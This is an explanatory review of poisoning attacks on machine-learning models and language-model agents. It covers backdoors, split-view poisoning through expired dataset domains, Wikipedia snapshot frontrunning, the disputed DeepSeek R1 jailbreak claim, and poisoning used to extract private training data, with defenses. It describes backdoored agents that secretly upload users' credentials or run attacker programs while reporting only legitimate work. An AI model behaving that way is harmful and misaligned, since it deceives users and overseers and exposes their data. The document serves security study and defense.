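# Model poisoning combined with conventional cyberattacks on integrity and confidentiality

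## What poisoning is, and what integrity and confidentiality mean for a model

In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts a machine-learning model's training data, training process or weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers demonstrated early versions in the 2000s against spam filters and computer-worm detectors. Attention has since moved to large language models, which learn from text gathered across the public web. Many of these models now work as agents that run commands, edit files and call other software on a user's behalf.

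Poisoning and conventional computer intrusion have largely separate literatures. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of models and leaves attacks on the surrounding platforms to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. But an attacker can combine the two, for example by using a stolen password to get into a training dataset or by poisoning a model so that it reveals passwords. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, add that someone who already has access to a network will often find it easier to tamper with the AI components there than to mount the mathematical attacks common in the academic literature.

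### Integrity and confidentiality

Security engineers traditionally protect three properties of a system: confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies them to AI. Confidentiality means only authorised people see the weights, the training data, the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens that grant access to systems), and what users type and the replies they get. Integrity means nobody has changed the data, code or weights without authorisation. Availability means the service keeps running, and Banerjee and Aarne think commercial pressure already largely ensures this.

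Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, use "privacy" where a security engineer would write "confidentiality", and they apply it both to the theft of a model's weights or architecture and to leaks of its training data. They define an integrity violation as an outcome in which the system fails at its intended task and produces what the attacker wants. By that definition, a cleverly worded input can violate a model's integrity without any change to its weights.

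Text from the public web is hard to classify under either definition. Someone who publishes a misleading page on their own website has made no unauthorised change, and the developer who collects the page gets an intact copy. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, can confirm that the file has not changed since collection, but not whether the page was misleading to begin with.

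### One model, from data collection to use

A company building a language model to help programmers starts with data. Crawlers gather web pages and public code, contractors label examples, and preprocessing scripts clean and filter the result. An outsider can alter this data without breaking into any system, either by publishing a web page or code repository for crawlers to collect, or by buying expired web domains that a published dataset still links to. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" put text in public repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on, and so gave users a way past its safety guardrails. An intruder inside the company can go further and edit the labels, scripts or filters. At this stage, any private or licensed data is worth stealing, and so are the filtering rules, because they show what sort of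 text gets through.

In pretraining, the next stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across billions or trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which others can adapt to their own purposes. An intruder can alter the data mixture, the training code or the third-party libraries that the code loads. An intruder can also steal partly trained weights, training methods and credentials on the training machines. Smith and Ingram recount an example from late 2022, when an attacker published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models. The installation tool gave priority to the malicious package, which collected usernames, system settings and files from users' home directories.

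A base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, so the developer adds post-training. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of example answers. Preference training follows, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, and then often reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. A customer may fine-tune the model again on its own records. Because most of this data is private, Banerjee and Aarne expect an attacker to need inside access, although they note that outsiders could poison the ratings users give a chatbot's answers. They also suspect that developers vet post-training data less strictly than web data. At this stage, an attacker can alter example answers or preference ratings, and can steal the datasets, which may hold customer or patient records.

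To release the model, the developer converts the weights into the format users need, often a compressed one with less precise numbers. A build pipeline (the automated system that tests, packages and publishes software) then ships the result. Attackers can exploit the conversion, since researchers have built models in which compression triggers hidden behaviour. An attacker with write access can also replace the approved weights with a set trained elsewhere, which is called a model swap. If the company does not plan to publish its weights, they are the obvious target for theft, along with any credential that lets someone publish in the company's name.

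Once the model is in use, programmers' questions and source code pass through it, and an attacker who compromises the service can read them. The model may also have memorised some of its training records, which an attacker can recover just by querying it, an attack called training-data extraction. Attackers can also still alter the model, because developers keep retraining it on new data and updating the software it runs on. Smith and Ingram cite researchers who, with physical access to the hardware, copied whole models by reading unencrypted traffic to and from a graphics processor.

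### Data poisoning, direct changes to weights, and backdoors

Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies part of the training data, and the developer then trains the model on it. In what NIST calls model poisoning, the attacker controls the model and its parameters. NIST associates model poisoning mainly with federated learning, where many participants send weight updates to a central server, and with supply-chain compromise, where a victim obtains a model from a supplier who has tampered with it.

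Data poisoning and model poisoning can overlap in practice. If a publisher fine-tunes a base model on poisoned conversations and offers it for download, the publisher has used data poisoning, but for anyone who downloads the model, the attack is model poisoning. The distinction mainly helps defenders decide where to look. Data poisoning leaves bad examples in a dataset, where an auditor has some chance of finding them. Direct changes to weights leave no trace in the data, but the weights no longer match what the training run produced. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude tampering easy to spot, because random changes make the model's measured error jump. They worry more about model swaps, and recommend signed checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and provenance records (tamper-resistant records of where the weights came from and how the developer processed them).

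Attackers often poison a model to install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger, activates it. The first published example dates from 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed the labels on those pictures. The trained classifier recognised ordinary pictures correctly but assigned the researchers' chosen label to any picture with the patch.

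This works because training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces the answers in its examples. If most examples show one answer and those with the trigger show another, the model can fit both groups by making its answer depend on the trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a model fine-tuned on a few poisoned examples alone may fail to learn the backdoor, while the same examples can produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples resolve an ambiguity by making the trigger the feature that distinguishes the two groups. A defender therefore cannot rely on clean data to dilute the poison, or judge a dataset by inspecting its examples one at a time.

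Poisoning can also work without a backdoor, by degrading a model's overall performance or changing its answers on a few chosen inputs. A secret loyalty, which is an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests, might not need a trigger.

### Three ways to combine poisoning with a conventional attack

An intrusion can give attackers the access they need to poison a model. In a hypothetical scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, set in 2028, intelligence operatives send targeted phishing messages to an AI company's staff and obtain the credentials of several pretraining engineers. They use this access to study the company's data filters, then publish code that the filters will let through. The company's next coding model learns to write subtly vulnerable software. The operatives never alter the training set from inside the company, but knowing how the filters work removes the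 main weakness of poisoning from outside, which is that an attacker cannot tell which documents will survive filtering.

Poisoning can also come first and cause the breach. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent that did what its user asked but also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside store when a hidden condition was met. Its reply mentioned only the legitimate work. An attacker who publishes such a model does not have to break into the victim's machine, because the victim installs the model and grants it access.

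In the remaining case, one intrusion breaches both confidentiality and integrity. Smith and Ingram describe misconfigurations that security researchers disclosed in 2024 in the build pipeline of TensorFlow, Google's framework for training models. An attacker could have used them to publish malicious releases of TensorFlow and to steal an access token for GitHub, the site that hosts its code. A malicious release would place the attacker's code inside the training process of everyone who installed it. The release would not itself be a poisoned model, but NIST counts control of source code among the routes to a backdoor.

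None of these three examples has a known victim. The phishing campaign is fictional, the credential-stealing agent ran in a laboratory, and the TensorFlow case is a weakness that researchers found. Smith and Ingram describe no attack that used it.

### Attack success rate and ordinary accuracy

Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate alone doesn't measure how the model behaves without the trigger. A model that printed nonsense in response to every input would score 100% on a backdoor meant to produce nonsense, but its owner would quickly discard it. Researchers therefore also report clean accuracy, the model's performance on inputs without the trigger, and often a false-positive rate, the share of ordinary inputs on which the malicious behaviour appears.

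*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing succeeded on 97% to 100% of images containing the trigger. The backdoors changed accuracy on clean digits by little more than one percentage point at most, and lowered accuracy on clean clothing images by at most 3.3 points. Mislabelling training images without adding a trigger visibly damaged ordinary performance. An owner who tested only for accuracy would therefore have noticed the mislabelling but missed the backdoor.

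Pallakonda and colleagues report all three measures for their agent, and include a control that had the same fine-tuning without the poisoned half of the data. These are their results for an agent built on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Model | Correct action on ordinary requests | Malicious action with the trigger present | Malicious action on ordinary requests |
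|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data only | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean and poisoned data | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% |

The poisoned agent scored slightly higher than the clean one on ordinary work, so someone choosing between them by benchmark results would have had a small reason to prefer the poisoned one.

Attack success rates from different papers are not always comparable, because researchers count attempts differently. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. Their headline success rate is 92.7%, the share of prompts on which the agent misbehaved at least once in 32 attempts. The rate per single attempt was 50.9%. With a rarer kind of trigger, the rates were 10.5% and 1.8%. The 32-attempt measure is suited to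 an attacker who needs to succeed only once against many users, while the single-attempt measure is closer to the risk in any one session.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need more poison to attack them, and the threat would shrink as models grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes had extra runs on half and double that amount. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned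 documents, placed at random.

Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. It took hold at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

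In these runs, the model responded to the trigger crudely, by producing gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is according to a language model. They took a rise of more than 50 as a sign of noticeable damage and observed rises above 200. They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it in a base model without further training.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for two other behaviours in smaller experiments. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. For Llama, increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the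 attack's success. However, the figure of 250 applies only to the gibberish backdoor in pretraining.

Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The team acknowledges that it did not test complex behaviour, such as malicious actions by an agent, or whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, which is some reason for caution about assuming that backdoors survive.

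Work from 2026 partly fills both gaps, mostly by testing other behaviours and other stages of training. The claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data has held up for fine-tuning, but the number needed varies widely. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 versions of their credential-stealing agent and found that none acquired a reliable backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studies adapters (small add-on sets of weights), 15 poisoned examples were enough for a 7-billion-parameter model, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 23. This result supports the worry that larger models are easier to poison, though it rests on two model sizes and a few runs of each.

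Adding 250 poisoned documents to the pretraining data has not been enough to compromise an agent. Hu and colleagues tried that number in five runs, on models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and none of the agents issued the malicious command after post-training. Their 92.7% result came from poisoning 0.1% of the training data, which they put at about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rarer kind of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent misbehaved in at least one of 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts.

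The smaller runs also do not show that a constant number of poisoned documents works across model sizes. The same 50,000 documents gave 20.8% success in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 2.5 times as much text. These figures are weak evidence in either direction, because each comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the larger model at the 0.1% poisoning rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The experiment also cannot show whether 250 documents failed to plant the backdoor or clean post-training removed it, because a base model has not yet learned the format in which an agent issues commands.

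Results conflict on whether poisoning generally survives post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and found that three of four attacks measurably persisted through fine-tuning and preference training. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The strongest backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiments survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning almost unchanged, at 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%.

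Backdoors that attackers plant later in training have sometimes been less persistent. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning cut the success rate of an agent's backdoor from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model's size, and reinforcement learning did not consistently remove what was left. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that had worked more than 90% of the time after poisoned fine-tuning. These studies differ in the behaviour, the stage of poisoning and the kind of clean training, so it is hard to say what determines whether a backdoor survives. The pretraining experiments also used models of at most 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest commercial ones.

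Even where 250 documents would be enough, an outsider has to get them into the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 0.13% of attempts to do this through web page comments would survive crawling and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would need to poison roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. Allowing for worse odds, they put the requirement at between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider within reach of automated commenting.

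## Buying lapsed web domains to change training data

An attacker who owns a web address listed in a published dataset has a much better chance of getting poisoned data into a training set than one who posts poisoned comments across the web. Everyone who downloads the dataset will request a file from that address, whereas crawlers and filters may drop the comments. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could alter a training set and studied what would follow. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could get altered data into a real dataset, and showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that many of the listed addresses were for sale.

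### Datasets published as lists of addresses

Most of the datasets they examined pair pictures with captions, and developers use them to train models that connect images with text. LAION-400M, released in 2021, has about 408 million pairs. Its maintainers publish the captions and the web addresses of the pictures, but not the pictures, partly because they take up so much storage. Those in LAION-5B, a larger successor, would fill several hundred terabytes. Copying other people's pictures also raises privacy and copyright problems. Each user therefore runs a program that visits every address and saves whatever the server returns.

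The pictures can change even though the dataset's list of addresses stays fixed. A curator may have found a photograph of a dog at an address in 2021, but someone who requests the same address two years later gets whatever the current owner has put there. An attack that exploits this is called split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different versions of the same dataset. The attacker can replace pictures only at addresses they control, and cannot edit the captions or add addresses to the list.

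An attacker could get that control by breaking into a website, but it is easier to wait until the owner stops paying for the domain. Once the registration expires, anyone can register the name. Links, software and email accounts set up under the old owner often still rely on it. For years, criminals have bought the domains of defunct banks, or of sites that once hosted code for other websites, and used them to serve malware or steal users' data. Split-view poisoning applies the same method to a dataset. The attacker needs no password, and does not need to know when anyone will download the data, because they control what the domain serves for as long as they own it.

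### What $60 could buy

In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and counted a domain as expired if no record of it existed. They then checked which of the expired domains a registrar would sell at the normal price. These are their results for five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Released | Pictures (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
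|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

Older datasets had generally lost more of their domains, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M came out while the team was writing the paper, and on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Its curators had taken nearly a year to collect it, long enough for some of the domains collected early on to expire.

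The paper's best-known figure is that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M. That is about 40,800 of the dataset's 408 million image-text pairs, at about 0.15 cents each. The price per pair rises once an attacker has bought the cheap domains that host many images. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of the dataset, or about 204,000 pairs, at up to half a cent each. The $60 figure uses registrar prices from July 2023 and covers one year of ownership.

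To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their domains, including some from each of the six. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server answered every request with a "not found" error, so nobody received altered data.

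"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" separately tested the effect on a model, using a private copy of LAION-400M. The researchers replaced pictures that an attacker could have controlled for at most $1,000, kept the original captions, and trained a model to match pictures with text. One test tried to make the model mislabel a chosen picture, and the other tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag an innocent picture as unsafe. Each attempt used 1,000 replaced pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The first attack worked on 60% of its targets and the second on about 90%, but these rates are rough because each test had ten targets and there was only one training run. An attacker with a particular aim also needs pictures with suitable captions, which the cheapest domains may not provide.

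Carlini and colleagues therefore showed that an outsider could control content that people were downloading, and that replacing it could poison a model trained for research. They did not poison a large production model, and they found no sign that anyone else had used the method. They searched for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed since each dataset's release. In Conceptual Captions 3M, the closest match was a domain whose new owner, a reseller, returned an advertisement in place of every picture. In LAION-400M, they inspected a few thousand of 5.6 million domains and found nothing malicious, though a sample of that size could have missed a small attack.

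### Snapshots of editable sites

Wikipedia has a related weakness that does not depend on expired domains. It forbids crawlers from copying the live site and instead publishes periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which developers use for training. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot process copies an article before they do, the malicious edit stays in that snapshot permanently. The process follows a published schedule and copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to arrive shortly before the article is copied, which the paper calls frontrunning.

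Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues used public records of past edits and reversions to estimate that an attacker could have got changes into 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were easier to poison, and the estimate for the most exposed was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when each article will be copied. The estimates don't account for limits on how fast one person can edit or bans on abusive accounts, either of which would make an attack on this scale unlikely. They also count only one attempt per article, although a persistent attacker could try again.

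Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern language model's training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* puts it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Poisoning 6.5% of those documents would affect about 0.004% of the corpus, though experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that even a tiny share can be enough for a simple backdoor.

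### Content hashes and delayed snapshots

Reviewers at the security conference that accepted the paper objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so exposes no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked these checks. They compared the attack to SQL injection, an old database attack that still causes damage because developers do not always apply the known fix.

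Curators can prevent split-view poisoning by adding the missing check, a content hash, which is a checksum of each picture published beside its address. The user's download program recomputes the checksum and discards any picture that does not match.

Checking hashes also discards pictures that changed for innocent reasons. Websites often resize, crop and recompress images, and any such change produces a different hash. Carlini and colleagues compared an original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M with a download from 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had matching hashes. Strict checking would have discarded 62% of the pictures still online. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small visual changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match it.

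Publishing hashes also does little if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, already included hashes. The team examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes. One of those two scripts left it to the user to run the check.

For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order over a full day. They estimated this would protect 89.5% of articles, as long as the attacker did not keep restoring the edit after moderators removed it. Another option is to delay each snapshot and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. On English Wikipedia, lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Both changes slow the release, and neither helps much with rarely visited articles, languages with few moderators,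 or edits that look correct to a human reader.

The team notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six datasets, four from LAION and two from the Conceptual Captions series, now come with hashes of their images. The team also added an option to check these hashes in img2dataset, the program that made roughly three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Users must turn the option on themselves, and the LAION-400M maintainers kept the hashes optional because many users would rather have the extra data. Three more datasets came out without hashes after the paper first appeared. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot weakness, but the paper reports no change to how snapshots are made.

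### Exposure in 2025 and 2026

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. Everyone who downloads a given crawl gets the same copy, so content hashes would add little protection. But a domain's owner, including someone who bought it after it expired, can change its pages before the next crawl. Carlini and colleagues had no ready defence against this, because Common Crawl has no moderators and no trusted earlier version of a page to compare against, and a legitimate page may change completely between crawls.

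They also did not test whether poisoned pages would get through the filters that developers apply after crawling, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out. The later study did this for simulated comments and then measured the effect on models. When 0.1% of the training tokens promoted one brand over a rival, a 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured that brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary fine-tuning, the gap was 2.6 points. The study suggests comparing successive crawls of the same page and treating newly added comments as higher risk. Developers could extend this check to pages whose main text has changed.

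There is evidence that deliberately bad text has reached these archives outside the laboratory. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that opponents of AI run on their own websites. Some trap crawlers in endless generated pages, and one, called Poison Fountain, serves them text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in Common Crawl, and one page in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. They also ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters used for StarCoder2, an open coding model. About two-thirds of the samples contained made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters check the code's form but don't test whether it is correct.

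These site owners did not need to buy expired domains, and 564 documents is a tiny number for an archive of this size. The findings show that the material entered the archive, but not that it changed a model. None of this newer work repeats the 2022 survey of expired domains, so it does not include a current price for the original attack.

The original demonstration by Carlini and colleagues did not contaminate Wikipedia or LAION, but some policy writing treats it as an actual incident. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) lists the work among "real-world" cases and describes both sources as contaminated. Concern about contaminated training data is still reasonable. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues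 (2026) consider it impractical for any one organisation to fully vet the public data and pretrained models it relies on.

### The DeepSeek R1 claim

The best-known claim that someone poisoned a major language model through public data concerns DeepSeek R1. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) wrote in *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post of 6 February, that R1 had learned to bypass its own safety rules from Pliny's public code repository. The repository held jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, for more than 25 models. Marco Figueroa works on 0DIN, a programme that pays people for finding flaws in generative AI.

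They observed that a short prompt referring to Pliny's jailbreaks led R1 to drop its usual restrictions, apparently without searching the web. They inferred that the repository was in R1's training data. Figueroa also noted that a participant in an online discussion in July 2024 had predicted that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models. The timing fits, but it would also fit for any other text that was online in 2024 and that DeepSeek collected.

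Banerjee and Aarne treat the episode as established and use it as their example of integrity attacks already happening in the wild. Their only source is the 0DIN post, so their account does not independently confirm the episode.

The post does not show that the repository was in R1's training data, and it reports no control test, such as trying similar requests that did not mention Pliny. The jailbreak may have worked simply because R1 was easy to jailbreak. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco evaluation in which attacks on R1 succeeded with every prompt tried from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. One more successful prompt is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

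In a similar episode reported by The Stack, a technology news site, Pliny got an Alibaba Qwen chatbot to produce obscene song lyrics. Some observers called this training-data poisoning, but Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, disagreed. He said the chatbot had used its search tool, found Pliny's repository and followed what it read there. He classed this as indirect prompt injection, which doesn't require altering a model's training because the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads while answering.

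Figueroa and Pliny say that R1 had no live connection, which would rule out the same explanation. Anyone with enough hardware could check this by running R1 offline, because DeepSeek published its weights. The test would not show whether R1 learned the behaviour from the repository. Even if it did, calling it deliberate poisoning would require evidence that Pliny posted the jailbreaks to change future models, and not just for other people to use.

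## Poisoned contributions that expose other people's training data

Someone who contributes records to a private training set normally cannot read other people's records. But a contributor who can also query the finished model can submit poisoned records that make it leak some of that data. The attacker does not need to break into a system, because many services already let ordinary users supply training data and query the resulting model.

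In conventional security, attackers can sometimes use an attack on integrity to break confidentiality. In a padding oracle attack, for example, someone who alters an encrypted message and watches how the recipient's system reacts can work out what the message says. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) introduced the equivalent for training data, in which an attacker adds records to a dataset to learn about other people's records in it. Earlier attacks with a similar aim gave the attacker more power, such as control of the training code. In *Truth Serum*, the attacker adds some records once and after that can only query the model.

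### Memorisation, membership inference and extraction

Researchers track a model's training with the loss, a number that falls as the model gives the correct text a higher probability. Much of the fall comes from learning general patterns, which lowers the loss equally on text the model has never seen. Memorisation is the part of the fall specific to a record, and it grows as the record is repeated in the training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned Google's small Gemma-2-2B model on data containing 50 email addresses and phone numbers. They could recover none of them when each appeared once, 36% when each appeared five times and 98% when each appeared 50 times.

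In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tests whether it was in the training set. The answer can be sensitive. For example, a person's presence in medical trial data may reveal a diagnosis. Most methods check whether the model's loss on the record is unusually low. Most records an attacker might test were never in the training set, so a useful test must produce few false positives. Researchers therefore often report the share of members a test finds when it wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members. The method in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) detected 14.0% of members at that rate without any poisoning, compared with 1.8% for earlier methods.

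Training-data extraction recovers content that the attacker does not already have. Success at extraction does not guarantee success at membership inference, or the reverse. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that a model can output a memorised string for reasons unrelated to the private copy. Noor and colleagues also found that a recent membership test was barely better than chance at predicting which memorised values they could extract, scoring 0.54 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

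### Turning ordinary records into outliers

To expose a victim's record, an attacker needs the model to behave differently depending on whether the victim's copy is in the training data. Adding more copies of the record doesn't achieve this, because the model would then memorise it whether or not the victim had contributed it. Even without poisoning, an outlier changes the model noticeably, whereas a typical record changes it little because the model can predict that record from the others. Tramèr and colleagues used poisoned data to turn typical records into outliers.

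The first experiments tested this on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. For each of 250 target pictures, the attacker added copies with a wrong label. These copies train the model to give the wrong answer, but the victim's correctly labelled picture counteracts them if it is also in the training set. Without poison, the model's confidence that one picture showed a ship was between 99.99% and 100% when the picture was in the training set, and between 99.98% and 100% when it was not. No attacker could reliably tell these apart. With 16 poisoned copies, the confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% when the picture was in the training set, and between 0% and 2.4% when it was not, so any confidence above 2.4% revealed that the picture had been used in training.

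Eight poisoned copies per target raised the share of members detected from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Detection rose most for the records that had been hardest to detect. For the hardest 5% of pictures, four poisoned copies raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%. An audit of an unpoisoned model can therefore badly underestimate the risk to typical records. In this experiment, poisoning all 250 targets at once also noticeably lowered the classifier's accuracy, from 92% to 88%.

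To test extraction, the team trained small versions of the GPT-2 language model on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text containing hidden random six-digit numbers. The attacker ranked all million possible numbers by the model's loss and guessed in that order. Poisoning 64 sentences cut the median number of guesses from 9,018 to 230. This attacker had the unusual advantages of seeing the model's probabilities, training similar models for comparison and choosing the text before the secret. When the attacker knew that text but could not choose it, poisoning reduced the average guesswork about 3.5-fold, compared with 16-fold for the full attack.

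Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, applied a related idea to secrets in a fixed format, such as US Social Security numbers. The attacker had to know the text around each secret, and added records that made every wrong number less likely. In the version where the attacker contributed only data, three Llama models gave at least 98 of 100 target secrets a probability above 50%. Without poison, none of the secrets reached that level. The attacker prepared the poison on a substitute model with the same architecture as the victim's.

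### Extracting questions from crowdsourced data

Furukawa and Oprea (2026) removed most of these requirements in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. They consider a company that fine-tunes a model on questions and answers from many users, one of whom is malicious. This attacker knows the subject of the dataset, but does not know any of the other users' records or which base model the company uses, and sees only the text that the fine-tuned model returns. Unlike in attacks by malicious model suppliers, the base model has not been compromised.

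An ordinary training record pairs a question with its answer. The attacker submits some of these records and, for each one, adds a second record that pairs a request for a question on that topic with the question itself. The model learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including questions that other people contributed. The attacker can then recover some of those by asking for questions on many topics.

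The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two public datasets, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mathematics) and AceReason (mathematics and coding). Each fine-tuning set had 5,040 benign records. These are the shares of other contributors' questions that the models reproduced almost word for word in at least one reply:

| Model | OpenMathInstruct-2, no poison | OpenMathInstruct-2, 50 poisoned pairs | AceReason, no poison | AceReason, 50 poisoned pairs |
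|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.84% | 4.55% | 1.19% | 0.84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.31% | 2.79% | 1.90% | 5.85% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.85% | 3.15% | 1.21% | 5.97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.38% | 8.84% | 1.84% | 2.28% |

For Qwen2.5-14B on OpenMathInstruct-2, the rise from 2.38% to 8.84% is an increase from about 120 of the 5,040 benign questions to about 446. Before fine-tuning, the model reproduced about two (0.04%), so the fine-tuned model was not simply guessing common exercises or recalling them from pretraining.

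The effect varied a lot by model and dataset. Poisoning raised extraction nearly fivefold for Mistral-Nemo on AceReason and barely changed it for Llama on OpenMathInstruct-2, while extraction fell after poisoning for Qwen2.5-7B on AceReason. Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because the paper gives both 2.77% and 3.18% for Llama on OpenMathInstruct-2 with 100 poisoned records.

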